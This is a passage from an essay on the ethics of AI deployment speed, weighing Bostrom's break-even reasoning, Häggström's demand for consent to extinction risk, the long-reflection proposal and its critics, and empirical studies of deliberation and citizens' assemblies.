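The break-even rule counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom earlier estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> more people could live on Earth in the future. If they are included, a one-year delay in which 60 million people die is justified if it reduces the risk of extinction by six in a billion. In a 2003 paper, he calculated that reducing that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On this reasoning, almost any delay that reduces the risk at all is justified, so the result depends mainly on whether possible people count as much as living ones.

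The rule also leaves out who gains and who loses. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. An 80-year-old with heart disease can't wait ten years for a safer system, but a healthy child can. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for speed, provided they get the treatments, as his model assumes everybody does. If rich countries kept the treatments for a generation, a poor family would bear the full risk for a small part of the benefit.

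David Seidman, a political scientist who wrote about drug regulation in the 1970s, noted that the balance of risks and benefits depends on values that people may not share and cannot easily quantify. No formula can settle such disagreements, so it matters who decides.

### Consent to risk

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who comes to a bridge that has begun to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, who refuse. Häggström complains that AI companies haven't even asked the people they are putting at risk.

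Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model, because the risks add up. If 35 releases each carried a separate 2 per cent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all.

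A doctor needs the patient's consent before an operation, but this rule does not transfer easily to a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, but without vetoes some people would face a risk they had refused. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, after elections in which AI is a central issue and voters are well informed. Replying to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*, he goes further and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent and doubts, though he has no survey to show it, that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction for the prospect of living to 1,000.

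The best reply to Häggström is that delay also imposes deaths on people who did not agree to it. Someone with an incurable disease might accept the gamble that a healthy majority rejects. Most legal and medical traditions treat exposing people to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them, which favours Häggström, but these traditions are rarely applied to anything on the scale of 60 million deaths a year. There is also no way to hold a world vote. National elections can provide some of what he wants, though the American voters who named AI as a major issue in November 2026 were not choosing an acceptable level of risk.

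*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives another reason not to leave the choice to developers. In its model, a few per cent risk of catastrophe can be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but it is rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept an even higher risk. An ageing billionaire may sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe and still take risks that his grandchildren would refuse.

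### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. He calls this period the long reflection. People would continue with science, art and the fight against poverty but put off irreversible changes. The philosopher William MacAskill defended a similar ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Educated people in many societies once took slavery for granted, and he worries that a powerful technology could make the moral mistakes of our time permanent.

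In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. Governments would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons, the ownership of space or the rights of digital minds. At ten times the usual speed, science would have advanced nearly six years during biologists' seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think people can leave all these decisions to later AI systems, because some will come before such systems are ready. They recommend preparing now, while Amodei hopes that a slower pace would leave more time.

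The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He thinks only a very strong world government could prevent the many small changes in technology and habits that add up to something irreversible, and that such a government might never give up its power. MacAskill partly agrees. He writes that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values, and he doubts that a full long reflection will ever happen. He would settle for a world with many different societies that can learn from one another.

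Another objection is that people often learn what is right by trying things. In 1972 the theologian Paul Ramsey argued against in vitro fertilisation because nobody could first prove that it would not harm the child. The first such baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978, and after millions of other births few people still object for that reason. Further discussion would not have provided this evidence. But doctors could have stopped if the first children had been ill. Learning from use is a good method when failures are small and reversible, as Collingridge recommended, but not when the first failure could leave no chance to correct it.

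### Does discussion improve judgement?

The case for deliberation also assumes that it improves people's judgment. Experiments suggest that this depends on how people deliberate. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about 60 people in Colorado into small groups, each mostly liberal or mostly conservative. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, most groups held more extreme views than their members had before, and disagreed less among themselves. A company whose staff all chose to build AI may have the same problem when it debates whether to continue.

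In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought together 523 American voters with a wide range of views for a long weekend near Dallas, gave them balanced briefings, and had moderators lead small group discussions. On most of the issues that divided the parties most sharply, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together, while a control group changed much less.

People who agree can still be wrong. Researchers can check accuracy only on questions with known answers, and whether to build superintelligence isn't one of them. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some then discussed their answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of answers people had given alone.

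Discussion may also matter less than information. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury of 12 people who considered the future of a road through a rainforest in Queensland. The jurors' opinions changed mostly while they visited the site and listened to witnesses, before their formal discussions began. If that is typical, access to good evidence is at least as valuable as more meetings, and a company that keeps its safety tests secret makes public deliberation worse, however long it lasts.

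Citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly chosen residents for several weekends, have had mixed influence. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a much more liberal law than many politicians had expected. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the assembly's members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

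An assembly of this kind can show what ordinary people conclude once they know the evidence, though it can't give consent on behalf of 8 billion people. It takes only months, and research can continue while it meets. By the break-even rule, deliberation that causes no delay is worth having even if it reduces the risk only slightly.
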